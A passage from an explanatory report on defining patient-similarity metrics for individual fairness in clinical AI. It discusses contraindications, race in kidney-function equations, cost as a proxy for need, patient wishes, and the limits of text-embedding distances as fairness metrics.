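A single fact can also reverse a decision. Suppose another patient, Nell, matches Nora in everything except Nora's penicillin allergy. A metric that gives equal weight to 20 facts would place them 0.05 apart. Under the Lipschitz condition, a model that always gives Nell penicillin would have to give it to Nora at least 95% of the time. To keep Nora safe, it would have to withhold penicillin from Nell too and give her a second-choice drug for no medical reason. An embedding model that placed their notes 0.05 apart would have the same effect, and an auditor who trusted it would report the correct prescriptions as unfair.

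A simple repair is to let a contraindication override everything else:

d = max(c, w)

Here w is the weighted sum, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is 1 if exactly one of the two patients has a contraindication to the treatment, and 0 otherwise. For penicillin, the distance between Nora and Nell is now 1, so the condition allows opposite prescriptions. For a drug unrelated to the allergy, c is 0 and they are close again.

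Laboratory cutoffs are harder to handle. Doctors should not prescribe metformin, a diabetes drug, to patients whose estimated kidney function is below 30, in the usual units. Two patients at 29 and 31 therefore get different decisions, although the gap between them is well within the error of the estimate. A hospital could build the cutoff into the metric, for example like this:

d = 0.01 × (difference in kidney function) + 0.9 if the cutoff lies between the two patients

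The patients at 29 and 31 are then 0.92 apart, while two patients at 31 and 33 are only 0.02 apart. This formula is mathematically sound because it satisfies the triangle inequality. But the fairness test can no longer detect a badly chosen cutoff, because the metric already counts patients on opposite sides of it as very different. Such a jump is justified for a true allergy, which makes the drug dangerous for one patient and not for the other. For a cutoff on a continuous scale, it is usually better to keep the two patients close and assess the cutoff separately, as with the sepsis alert.

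The meaning of a cutoff can also depend on a patient's treatment. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns intensive care staff of circulatory failure up to 12 hours ahead. The training data did not record which patients had circulatory failure, so the researchers defined it as a lactate level above 2 mmol/L together with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. They later realised that this definition might not work for neurological patients, whose doctors use drugs to keep their blood pressure high. A neurological patient and a surgical patient who both have a pressure of 70 mmHg may be in very different states, so the metric has to count the drugs as well as the reading.

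### Age and sex

One way to keep a sensitive attribute from affecting decisions is to remove it from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. Gao and colleagues warn that this can harm patients, since age is an important predictor of sepsis and cardiovascular disease. Hoche and colleagues warn that hiding age or gender can make a medical model worse in ways that are themselves ethically troubling. Removing the attribute also may not work, because other facts about the patient can reveal it. Gao and colleagues cite work in which machine learning models inferred patients' race from medical images, and a later section covers whether text embeddings also carry traces of sensitive attributes.

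Yet age can also lead to unfair treatment. Gao and colleagues give the example of a hospital readmission model that can flag elderly patients as high-risk disproportionately often, even when their health is similar to younger patients'. The elderly patients may then undergo needless interventions and stress. If the metric gave age a large weight, this would not count as unfair, because a healthy 75-year-old would be far from a healthy 45-year-old.

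Whether the metric should count an attribute depends partly on what the attribute stands for. When a surgeon hesitates to operate on a 75-year-old, age often stands for frailty. If the record includes a good measure of frailty, such as walking speed, the metric can count that and give age less weight. Without one, leaving age out may make a frail patient look similar to a robust one.

Whether sex should count also depends on the clinical question. The acne drug isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, so for that prescription a metric should separate patients who could become pregnant from those who could not. It would put a woman who has had a hysterectomy close to a man, whereas a metric that counted sex would put them far apart. But sometimes no single fact can replace sex. Multiple sclerosis is more common in women for reasons that ordinary patient records don't capture, so a model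 that estimates its risk may need the patient's sex as an input. For pain from a broken wrist, sex should add nothing to the distance between patients.

### Race and kidney function

For race, the longest-running dispute is about the equation used to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring GFR is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A 2009 equation also multiplied the estimated GFR (eGFR) by 1.159 if the patient was Black, and a new version in 2021 removed race.

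Here are the results for two 50-year-old men who both have a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dl:

| Patient | eGFR, 2009 equation | eGFR, 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 18.5 | 19.7 |
| Black man | 21.4 | 19.7 |

In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. Under the 2009 equation, the white man qualified and the Black man had to wait until his kidneys got worse. In Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; ‘more work ahead’* (2021), the physician Delgado, who co-chaired the US task force that reconsidered the equation, says transplant referral was the biggest concern of those who wanted race removed.

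Delgado says that researchers began including race in 1998 because it helped them estimate GFR from creatinine more accurately. Earlier studies had found that Black participants had higher creatinine, on average, than other participants with the same measured GFR. The developers of the 2021 equations tested several versions against measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median errors, where a plus sign means the equation overestimated kidney function.

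| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine equation, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| The same equation without the multiplier for race | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021 creatinine equation, without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |
| 2021 equation with creatinine and cystatin C, without race | −0.1 | +2.9 |

Removing race from the creatinine equation thus made the errors less equal, widening the gap between the groups from 3.2 to about 7.5. Simply dropping the race multiplier, as some hospitals had done, was worse for Black patients than fitting a new equation. In a study of 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease, Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) also found that dropping the multiplier could produce large errors for some patients.

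Opponents of the multiplier reply that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that a single number for all Black patients ignores how much they differ. A multiplier can be right on average but wrong for a patient whose transplant depends on it. Dividing patients into Black and non-Black also misses other differences. Early data had suggested that the 2009 equation substantially overestimated kidney function in Indian patients, according to *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population*.

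Whether underestimating or overestimating kidney function does more harm depends on the decision, so neither creatinine equation is best for every use. Underestimating a Black patient's kidney function can get them onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug they could safely take. For other patients, an overestimate can delay a diagnosis of kidney disease or expose them to a drug their kidneys cannot handle.

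A better measurement removes much of the conflict. Cystatin C is a blood protein whose level depends less on race than creatinine's does. The equation that combines the two doesn't use race, and its gap between groups is nearly as small as the 2009 equation's. According to the review *CYSTATIN C*, the European federation of clinical laboratories recommends using the cystatin C test more. For creatinine alone, the federation still supports the 2009 equation, but without the values for Black patients. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions in the United States are giving up clinical tools that use race.

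A metric for kidney decisions should therefore count the best available estimate of kidney function and give race itself a weight of zero. Even then, race can still affect the metric through eGFR. If the metric uses eGFR from the 2009 equation, race alone puts the two men in the example 2.9 points apart. If it also includes a jump at the transplant cutoff of 20, the men end up far apart, and listing only the white man would pass a fairness test. A clinical note from before the change may give the eGFR without naming the equation, so anyone who compares old notes, by hand or by embedding, may bring race into the comparison without noticing.

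Waiting time looks neutral but can preserve such an error. Because the old equation delayed some Black candidates for kidney transplants, a metric that counted years on the list would, before the correction, have treated a Black candidate and a white candidate with equally long-standing kidney failure as different. Since 2023, the US transplant network has required transplant programmes to request extra waiting time for the Black candidates affected (HealthDay, *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals*, 2026). By June 2025, more than 21,000 candidates had gained time, with a median of 1.7 years (epocrates, *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients*, 2026). Researchers linked the policy to 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, at least in the short term. The study was not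 a randomised trial, so other changes in those years may account for part of the increase.

### When cost stands in for need

Past discrimination can distort the facts used to compare people, which makes similarity hard to define. Kusner and Loftus make this point in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A well-known medical example is the model that used health-care costs as a stand-in for need, which Obermeyer and colleagues examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

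Hospitals used the model's scores to choose patients for a programme that offers extra nursing and appointments to people with complex health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, insurance claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The model's inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and past costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

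The model predicted cost well. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs the next year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions on average (4.8 versus 3.8). They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

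The explanation is unequal access to care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than care for White patients. All the patients had insurance, so insurance alone cannot explain the gap. The researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport and work, and to doctors' bias and patients' distrust of the health system.

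Suppose a hospital had used expected cost as its similarity metric. A Black patient with five conditions and a white patient with four could have the same expected cost, which would put them at distance 0. That is too close if the sicker patient needs the programme more. Two equally sick patients could be $1,801 apart, which is too far. The model would easily have passed an individual fairness test based on this metric, because its scores tracked cost closely.

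Accuracy would not have warned the hospital either. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted, and looked at the patients each one placed above the 97th percentile:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Share of the group who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
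| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models selected patients with high costs and poor health, so any of their targets could seem a reasonable measure of need. But the share of Black patients among those selected almost doubled from the first model to the third. So a proxy for need can look good on average and still produce the wrong distances for one group.

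Changing what the model predicted greatly reduced the bias. The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They did not add race or change the training method. The equivalent fix for a similarity metric is to change what the distance measures, which rescaling a cost-based distance would not do.

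### What the record leaves out

Counting chronic conditions is better than counting dollars, but a condition appears in the record only if the patient saw a doctor who looked for it, found it and wrote it down. Each step is less likely for someone with poor access to care. Xu and colleagues note that patients of low socioeconomic status may have less data in their health records, and Gao and colleagues report that patients from low-income backgrounds have more missing measurements. Obermeyer and colleagues' count of conditions may therefore understate how much sicker the Black patients were.

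Suppose two women have diabetes and early kidney disease. One sees a regular doctor, and her record lists both diagnoses. The other visits only the emergency department, and her record lists neither. A metric that counts recorded conditions puts the second woman close to a healthy patient and far from the first. A text embedding can make the same mistake because it works from the same record, and a note that doesn't mention diabetes may mean that the patient doesn't have it or that nobody tested for it.

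A metric can count missing test results separately from normal ones, but the meaning of a missing result depends on the setting. Doctors order tests when they are worried, so a missing lactate result in intensive care may mean that the patient looked well. In a clinic, a missing result may mean that the patient couldn't afford the visit. The metric should treat a missing result as a sign of health only in the first case.

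Some measurements are less reliable for certain patients. Xu and colleagues report that pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen from light passing through a finger, fail to detect low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. Two patients with the same reading may therefore need different amounts of oxygen. Similarly, Gao and colleagues note that family history of cancer is recorded less reliably for Black patients. They cite researchers who improved a model of colorectal cancer risk by including race, which in effect lets the model give family history less weight where it is less reliable. This is perhaps the best argument for including race in a metric, since a metric that ignores race would treat the records as equally reliable for all patients. But the argument depends on the quality of the data, so it no longer applies if a blood test gives the true oxygen level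 or a careful interview fills in the family history.

Whether social circumstances should count depends on the decision. A patient with no refrigerator may need a different plan for storing insulin, and someone who lives alone may need a longer stay after an operation. The metric should count these facts when the decision is how to plan a discharge, but not when it is who needs insulin or an operation, because there they would excuse giving poorer patients less. Leaving social circumstances out of a model can also do harm. Gao and colleagues describe a model of hospital stays and deaths in heart failure whose predictions differed more between ethnic and racial groups when it excluded them. Including them could make the model fairer without making it less accurate overall.

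### What the patient wants

Two patients can match in every medical and social fact and still need different decisions. Suppose two men have the same advanced lung disease and the same chance of surviving a cardiac arrest. One has told his doctor several times that he never wants a ventilator, and the other wants every possible treatment. Their distance should be 0 for predicting survival but close to 1 for deciding whether to attempt resuscitation.

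*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) applies this argument to systems that would infer what patients want when they can no longer speak for themselves. Hospitals had not yet adopted such systems when the paper was written. Ahmad argues that treating two patients alike because their clinical profiles match would erase their moral differences, and he suggests including recorded spiritual preferences or statements about comfort as features. He also warns that turning moral beliefs into distances is risky and that collecting them could compromise patients' privacy.

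The danger is greatest when a system infers a patient's values from the patient's group. Ahmad notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of historical mistrust. A metric that used ethnicity to guess a patient's wishes would confuse cultural differences with mistrust, and would be wrong about many individuals. The metric should count what the patient has said. If the patient has said nothing, it should treat the preference as unknown, and the family and doctors should decide.

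Ahmad argues that wrongly recommending a do-not-resuscitate order is worse than wrongly recommending treatment, because the patient may die before anyone can correct the mistake. A metric can place the two men far apart, but it cannot show which error is worse, because the distance between them is the same in both directions. That information belongs in the loss function, where a hospital can assign a much larger penalty to withholding treatment from someone who wanted it.

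Patients also change their minds, and someone who first chooses aggressive treatment may later prefer comfort. Ahmad warns against systems that preserve an outdated version of the patient and recommends recording the date of each statement. Two patients with identical written wishes may not be alike if one signed the form last week and the other signed it ten years ago, before falling ill.

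## How has text-embedding distance been used as the metric?

Much of the information a clinical similarity metric should use is in doctors' free-text notes. A hospital's database may have a field for penicillin allergy, but how a pain began, what help a patient has at home and what she thinks about ventilators usually appear only in a note. Someone has to turn these facts into numbers before a weighted formula can use them, whereas an embedding model can process the note directly.

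### The case for embeddings

Embeddings also need no labelled pairs. A set of 1,273 cases contains about 810,000 pairs, far more than any panel of clinicians could rate. An embedding model processes each case once, and calculating the cosines for all the pairs then takes very little compute.

Embeddings can also match different names for the same thing. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes two exam questions about arthritis patients whose blood counts fell after they started a new drug. Each question asks which of five substances would have prevented this. One list includes cobalamin, pyridoxine and mesna, while the other gives the same three substances as vitamin B12, vitamin B6 and 2-mercaptoethanesulfonate. A program that counts shared words would find only two options in common, although all five match. An embedding model trained on enough medical text might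 recognise the other three.

Yeo and Chen (2020), in *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation*, made a similar argument when they applied individual fairness to models that complete sentences. Changing "woman" to "man" in a prompt changes one word, and so does changing "woman" to "potato", but the first two words are much closer in meaning. Yeo and Chen therefore suggested that the metric should take semantic similarity, or likeness of meaning, into account. They wrote the fairness condition as

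|E[b(C(u))] − E[b(C(v))]| ≤ d(u, v),

where C(u) is a random completion of the prompt u, b scores how biased a completion is, and E is the average over many completions.

They left the choice of a semantic metric to future work. They assumed that prompts such as "The woman works as" and "The man works as" were similar, and collected 25 completions of each prompt from two language models, GPT-2 and XLNet. The bias score measured how strongly the word embedding of the completed profession pointed in a female direction. For GPT-2, it averaged 0.096 after female prompts and 0.009 after male ones. Whether that gap of 0.087 breaks the condition depends on d, which they never gave a value. The gap also depended on the word embeddings used to measure it, shrinking about fourfold, to 0.022, when they repeated the analysis with embeddings adjusted to remove gender stereotypes.

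### Metric-Fair Prompting

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to medicine in December 2025. They tested Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, on the 1,273 test-set questions of MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Each question has five options, and most describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, a cause or a treatment.

A separate embedding model, Qwen3-4B, first embeds every question. A program then pairs each question with the other question whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Qwen3-14B receives both questions in a single prompt and answers them together.

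The model is prompted to act as a classifier. It should identify the decisive clinical features, such as signs, laboratory results and contraindications, and then give each pair of question and option a separate score, f(x). A positive score marks the option as correct, a negative score marks it as wrong, and the size of the score indicates confidence. The option with the highest score becomes the answer.

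The fairness rule, modelled on the Lipschitz condition, is that similar cases should receive similar scores. If two questions share decisive clinical features, the model should prefer consistent answers unless there is a clear clinical conflict. It should also base its decisions on those features, not on sensitive attributes.

A question can be the nearest neighbour of several others, so it may appear in more than one pair. The 1,273 pairs produce 2,546 answers, an average of two per question. If the answers to a question differ, the method prompts the model to re-examine the pair and give its confidence, then keeps the answer with the higher confidence.

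Qwen3-14B answered 68% of the 1,273 questions correctly when it saw them one at a time with a standard instruction, and 84% with Metric-Fair Prompting. The difference is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were on the test, since with this many questions, that would rarely move either score by more than three percentage points.

### What the gain measures

Both figures measure accuracy, the share of answers that match the exam's answer key. Wang and colleagues report no measure of fairness, such as how often similar patients received conflicting answers or how often an answer changed with the patient's age.

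The method could make a model's answers more consistent by making them more accurate, but so could a larger model or a better medical textbook in the prompt, and neither requires a similarity metric. If two patients need the same answer and the model's errors are independent, a model that is right 68% of the time answers both correctly 46% of the time. At 84% accuracy, that rises to 71%.

The procedure did generate one direct measure of inconsistency, which is how often the model answered the same question differently depending on which question accompanied it. Each such conflict breaks the Lipschitz condition under every metric, because a question is always at distance 0 from itself. The review prompt removes these conflicts from the final answers, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many there were. That count would measure how much one patient's answer depends on another patient's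 record.

It is also unclear what caused the gain in accuracy. The only baseline is the standard single-question prompt, which differs from Metric-Fair Prompting in several ways at once. There is no control with randomly chosen pairs. Four further comparisons would help to separate the possible causes:

| Condition to compare with Metric-Fair Prompting | What the comparison would isolate |
|---|---|
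| One question at a time, with the same instruction to find decisive features | The effect of reading a second question |
| Randomly chosen pairs, with the same prompt | The effect of choosing similar questions |
| Nearest neighbours, without the rule about similar scores | The effect of the fairness rule |
| Nearest neighbours, with one answer per question and no review | The effect of repeated attempts |

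Later work makes it plausible that reading cases together helps even without a fairness rule. *Batch-of-Thought* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that processed related questions together. Accuracy improved across three model families and six benchmarks, and the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better. As *JAF* (2026) describes the system, one agent drafts answers with reasons for a batch of questions, and a second agent reviews the whole batch for inconsistencies and shared patterns. The review is meant to find mistakes, and it doesn't require the claim that the questions describe people who deserve equal treatment.

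Similarity between the grouped questions may still matter. Yang and colleagues tried batches of one, four and eight questions, and the intermediate size often gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. According to *JAF*, larger batches did worse partly because their questions were more varied, which made comparison less useful. Random pairs might therefore do worse than nearest neighbours in Wang and colleagues' experiment too. That would show that embeddings are good at finding helpful study material, but not that they can measure how similarly two patients should be treated.

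*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) uses embedding similarity to choose worked examples for a prompt. For each MedQA test question, the researchers found the four training questions with the most similar embeddings and put them in the prompt with their correct answers. They presented this as a way to improve the prompt and made no claim about fairness.

### Three pairs of exam questions

Wang and colleagues print three pairs in full, with the model's answers, all of which are correct.

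| Pair | Cosine similarity | Embedding distance | Answer options in common | Same correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury after surgery | 0.9612 | 0.04 | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| Statistics of a drug trial | 0.9020 | 0.10 | 0 of 5 | No |
| Chest injury in a car crash | 0.8314 | 0.17 | 2 of 5 | Yes |

The liver patients are two women who developed fever, vomiting and abdominal pain after an emergency appendectomy abroad. Both had inhaled an anaesthetic and received one unit of blood. Their liver tests and biopsies match, and a harmful reaction to the anaesthetic caused both illnesses. This is the best of the three examples for individual fairness, because the women need the same diagnosis.

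The two women differ in more than their ages, 43 and 48, although Wang and colleagues write that age is the only difference. The younger woman had her operation in Haiti five days earlier, and the older woman had hers in Guatemala two weeks earlier. Hepatitis from a blood transfusion usually takes weeks or months to appear, so five days nearly rules it out, while two weeks is less conclusive. The younger woman's question also includes a high count of eosinophils, white blood cells that often increase in allergic reactions to drugs, while the older woman's includes no eosinophil count. The other blood tests still make a virus unlikely, so the answer is the same, but a reader needs some medical knowledge to see that these differences don't change it.

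The statistics pair has no patients to treat similarly. Both questions include the abstract of the same trial of an invented drug, pulmharkimab. One asks why the measurements in one group have a larger standard error (the group was smaller), and the other asks which method can compare the groups (analysis of variance). The shared abstract probably accounts for most of the similarity. The two questions should not be this close for the task of answering them, yet the embedding places them closer together than the crash victims, who share a diagnosis.

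The crash victims are two men who were driving without seat belts and have bruised chests. The 27-year-old is conscious and in pain, with a blood pressure of 107/58 and a fast but regular heartbeat. The 46-year-old arrives unconscious, with a systolic pressure of 60 and an irregular pulse, and dies an hour later despite treatment. Both have a cardiac contusion (a bruised heart). A distance of 0.17 may be too large for making that diagnosis, which is the same for both men, and is far too small for deciding who should get the last intensive care bed.

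The answer options give the model another way to gain from reading the two crash cases together:

| Options for the 27-year-old | Options for the 46-year-old |
|---|---|
| **Cardiac contusion** | **Cardiac contusion** |
| **Pulmonary contusion** | **Pulmonary contusion** |
| Haemorrhage | Haemothorax |
| Myocardial infarction | Aortic dissection |
| Takotsubo cardiomyopathy | Cardiac tamponade |

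A test-taker who assumes that the two questions have the same answer can cross out three of the five options without knowing any medicine, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in five to one in two. The 27-year-old also has raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, which points to the heart rather than the lung. A test-taker who solves his case can then use the same assumption to answer the question about the other man.

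The liver pair allows a similar shortcut. Only the older woman's question lists a virus as a possible cause, a tempting wrong answer for a patient with fever, jaundice and a recent transfusion. Anyone who assumes both women have the same diagnosis can rule it out.

The printed answers don't prove that Qwen3-14B used this shortcut. But Wang and colleagues explain the crash result by noting that cardiac contusion is the only option plausible in both cases, and the prompt encourages consistent answers. They could test this explanation by showing the model the neighbouring question without its options. If much of the gain disappeared, the gain would be unlikely to carry over to a hospital, where clinicians aren't given five possible diagnoses to choose from.

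The three printed pairs may also be much closer than most, since Wang and colleagues call them the top three by similarity. The method pairs every question with its nearest neighbour, however distant, so if these three are the closest in the whole test set, nearly all the other pairs have a cosine of 0.83 or lower. The near-duplicates would then be far too few to account for 200 extra correct answers, and most of the gain would have come from pairs less alike than the two crash victims. A rule about equal treatment has even less justification for those pairs.

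### If someone enforced the rule

Wang and colleagues do not compute the scores that the prompt asks for or check whether those scores satisfy the Lipschitz condition. The required output contains only two question numbers and two letters. A language model can follow the instruction loosely, or appear to follow it, without calculating any score.

Computing the scores would not be enough, because they have no fixed scale. Suppose the correct option scores 3 for one patient and 1 for another at a distance of 0.04. The difference of 2 exceeds the distance, which breaks the condition. Dividing every score in the test by 100 reduces the difference to 0.02, which satisfies it. Each patient's highest-scoring option stays the same, so no answer changes. As long as no two different cases are at distance 0, the scores can always be shrunk enough to pass, so passing never requires changing an answer.

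Using probabilities between 0 and 1 would fix the scale but create another problem. The method treats each answer option as a separate case, even when the options are for the same patient. The texts of a right and a wrong option share the entire patient description and differ by only a few words, so their embeddings would probably be close together. If the right option has a probability of 0.90 and a wrong one is 0.05 away, the wrong one must have a probability of at least 0.85. To avoid this, the metric would have to place right and wrong answers far apart, which would require it to reflect the medical knowledge that the exam tests.

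The clause about a clear clinical conflict offers some protection. In the earlier example, Nora is allergic to penicillin and Nell is otherwise identical, and a good model would prescribe them different drugs because of the allergy. But that protection comes from the model's medical knowledge, which overrides the embedding distance. If the model fails to account for the allergy, the instruction to be consistent makes it more likely to give Nora the same drug as Nell.

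Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are "not always stable" and that theory does not yet fully explain them. They treat the general-purpose embedding as a starting point, and plan to use clinical supervision to learn similarity metrics for particular tasks, add human review and audit for bias.

### Comparing answers instead of patients

Other researchers use embeddings to compare what a model writes about different people. This measures the distance D between decisions, not the distance d between patients, but the results still show how well embeddings capture differences between texts.

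Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, developed a method called FiSCo for finding differences in the advice that models give to people of different genders, races and ages. FiSCo does not embed the answers. It uses a language model to split each answer into separate claims, and then checks whether the other answer supports, contradicts or leaves open each claim. In the basic version, the similarity of two answers is

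S = (number of supported claims) / (number of all claims),

counting the claims from both answers. FiSCo then tests whether answers given to different groups are less similar than answers given within the same group, which allows for the ordinary variation in what a model writes.

To check the similarity score on its own, the researchers asked annotators to read 383 sets of three answers and say which of two was closer in meaning to a reference answer, or whether both were equally close. They also built 600 synthetic cases in which they knew how the claims related. The table shows how often several measures agreed with the correct judgement:

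| Measure | Human-annotated answers | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| SBERT embeddings | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| SentenceT5 embeddings | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SimCSE embeddings | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Claim-by-claim comparison | 0.80 | 0.91 |

On the human-annotated answers, all three embedding models beat word counts, which supports the basic case for embeddings. Claim-by-claim comparison did better still, but it beat SimCSE by only 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.02 on each figure. Its advantage was clearer on the synthetic answers, which the researchers had built from separate claims, the same units that FiSCo compares. The texts were general advice and descriptions of people, not medical notes. The three embedding models date from 2019 to 2021, so newer ones might do better.

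Splitting a text into claims doesn't by itself keep a single decisive fact from being outweighed by the rest. Suppose the notes on Nora and Nell each contain 20 claims and differ only on the allergy. Then 38 of the 40 claims are supported by the other note, which gives a similarity of 0.95 and a distance of 0.05, the same as a metric that gives 20 facts equal weight. But the contradictory claim is visible, so a clinician can decide that it should count for more, whereas one minus a cosine doesn't show which facts differ. Comparing claims is much slower, since a large language model has to extract and check them for every pair.

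The choice of similarity measure can matter far more than it did in the FiSCo study. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to prompts that differed only in the social group they mentioned. They counted a pair of answers as a fairness failure if their similarity was below 0.9. For GPT-4o mini, cosine similarity between embeddings from BERT, an early language model, flagged at most 6.32% of pairs. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique based on which words tend to occur together, flagged 75.05%.

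Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis for their tool because it consistently flagged the most failures. That is a weak reason, since a measure that is sensitive to harmless changes in wording would also flag more pairs. In one of their example pairs, the first prompt is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and the second is about straight men. Good answers to the two could reasonably differ. The researchers acknowledge that some differences are appropriate and that similar answers can hide subtle unfairness, and they leave the final judgement to a human tester.

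### A tolerance that moves with the model

*Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem in models trained on intensive care records. Their embeddings come from series of clinical measurements, not from text, but the comparison again uses cosines. Each model predicts several things at once, such as death in hospital and length of stay. A common test of such models for fairness derives a tolerance from the distances between the model's own embeddings and counts any difference in predictions above that tolerance as unfair.

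Models that spread their embeddings further apart are therefore tested with a larger tolerance. On MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, the tolerances for four training methods ranged from 0.275 to 0.416, a ratio of 1.51. If two models made the same pair of predictions, 0.35 apart, the model with the smallest tolerance would fail and the model with the largest would pass.

Ding and colleagues recommend choosing one tolerance in advance and using it for every model. When they did this on eICU, another intensive care database, the method that had ranked last of seven for fairness moved to first, and the one that had ranked first moved to second. The new order is uncertain too, because the two scores were close (0.300 and 0.307) and each came from only three runs. But a ranking that can change this much once every model has the same tolerance is weak evidence of which model is fairer.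 The same problem arises with text embeddings if each developer supports a fairness claim with distances from its own model.

A fixed tolerance solves only the problem of comparing models. Ding and colleagues' test draws pairs of patients at random and applies the same tolerance to every pair, however similar the two patients are. On eICU, it compares one patient's score for the risk of death with another patient's score for length of stay. A score of 0.9 for a dying patient and 0.2 for someone about to go home would count as a violation, while a model that gave everyone 0.5 on both measures would have no violations. The embedding distance helps train some of the models and helps set the tolerance, but it no longer determines which patients should receive similar scores.

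## Does embedding distance follow clinical meaning or wording?

An embedding distance can place two cases close together although they need different decisions. Nora and Nell, whose notes match except for a penicillin allergy, could be such a wrongly close pair when a doctor is choosing an antibiotic. The distance can also place two cases far apart although they need the same decision. Two patients with the same heart failure could be a wrongly distant pair of this kind if one doctor writes "CHF" and the other writes "congestive heart failure".

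### What each error costs

Under the Lipschitz condition, a wrongly close pair forces a classifier to make mistakes. Suppose patient x needs a drug and patient y must not have it, so the right probabilities of treatment are 1 and 0. A classifier treats them with probabilities p(x) and p(y), so its errors are 1 − p(x) and p(y). If the patients are δ apart, the condition requires p(x) − p(y) ≤ δ, and therefore

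[1 − p(x)] + p(y) = 1 − [p(x) − p(y)] ≥ 1 − δ.

The bound holds for every classifier that satisfies the condition, regardless of its medical knowledge. At a cosine of 0.95, δ is 0.05 and the two errors sum to at least 0.95. The classifier can put all of this error on one patient, as in the penicillin example, or split it evenly by treating x 52.5% of the time and y 47.5%. Tossing a coin for each patient is hardly worse, with a total error of 1. Across 100 pairs like this one, a hospital should expect at least 95 wrong decisions out of 200.

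A different distance formula weakens the bound but doesn't remove it. The square root of 2 − 2cos(x, y), one of Schubert's true metrics, turns a cosine of 0.95 into a distance of 0.32, so the errors still sum to at least 0.68. Rescaling can remove the bound. If a hospital multiplies every embedding distance by 20, the pair moves from 0.05 to 1 and the right decisions become possible. But then every pair with a cosine of 0.95 or lower is at least 1 apart, and the condition no longer limits how differently a model treats them. This includes the two crash victims from MedQA, who had the same diagnosis and a cosine of 0.83.

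A wrongly distant pair doesn't force the classifier to make a mistake, but it allows unequal treatment. If two patients with the same need are 0.80 apart, a model may treat one of them 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time and still pass the fairness check. This error is also harder to discover than a wrongly close pair. Wrongly close pairs put correct decisions on the list of violations, where a clinician reviewing the list can notice them, but wrongly distant pairs never appear on it.

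### Why wording can outweigh meaning

Embedding models can score contradictory sentences as similar partly because of how they learn. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this similarity to the "distributional hypothesis", the idea that a word's meaning can be learned from the words around it. "Benign" and "malignant" have opposite meanings but appear near many of the same words, such as "tumour", "biopsy" and "margin". Contrastive training adds to the similarity by rewarding a shared topic. A page explaining that a scan found no tumour is a reasonable result for a search about tumours, but a surgeon needs to distinguish that patient from one who has a tumour.

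The human ratings behind a standard benchmark of sentence similarity also reward shared topic. Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that the rating scale starts at 0 for sentences on different topics, gives 0.2 to sentences that share a topic but are not equivalent, and has no rule for rating a sentence against its negation.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, observes that people usually reverse an instruction by adding or swapping a word or two, whereas restating it faithfully in fresh language replaces nearly all the words. Frias measured word overlap as the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. Overlap with the original sentence was about 0.72 for reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements. Any score that follows wording will therefore tend to place the reversal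 closer to the original than the restatement is.

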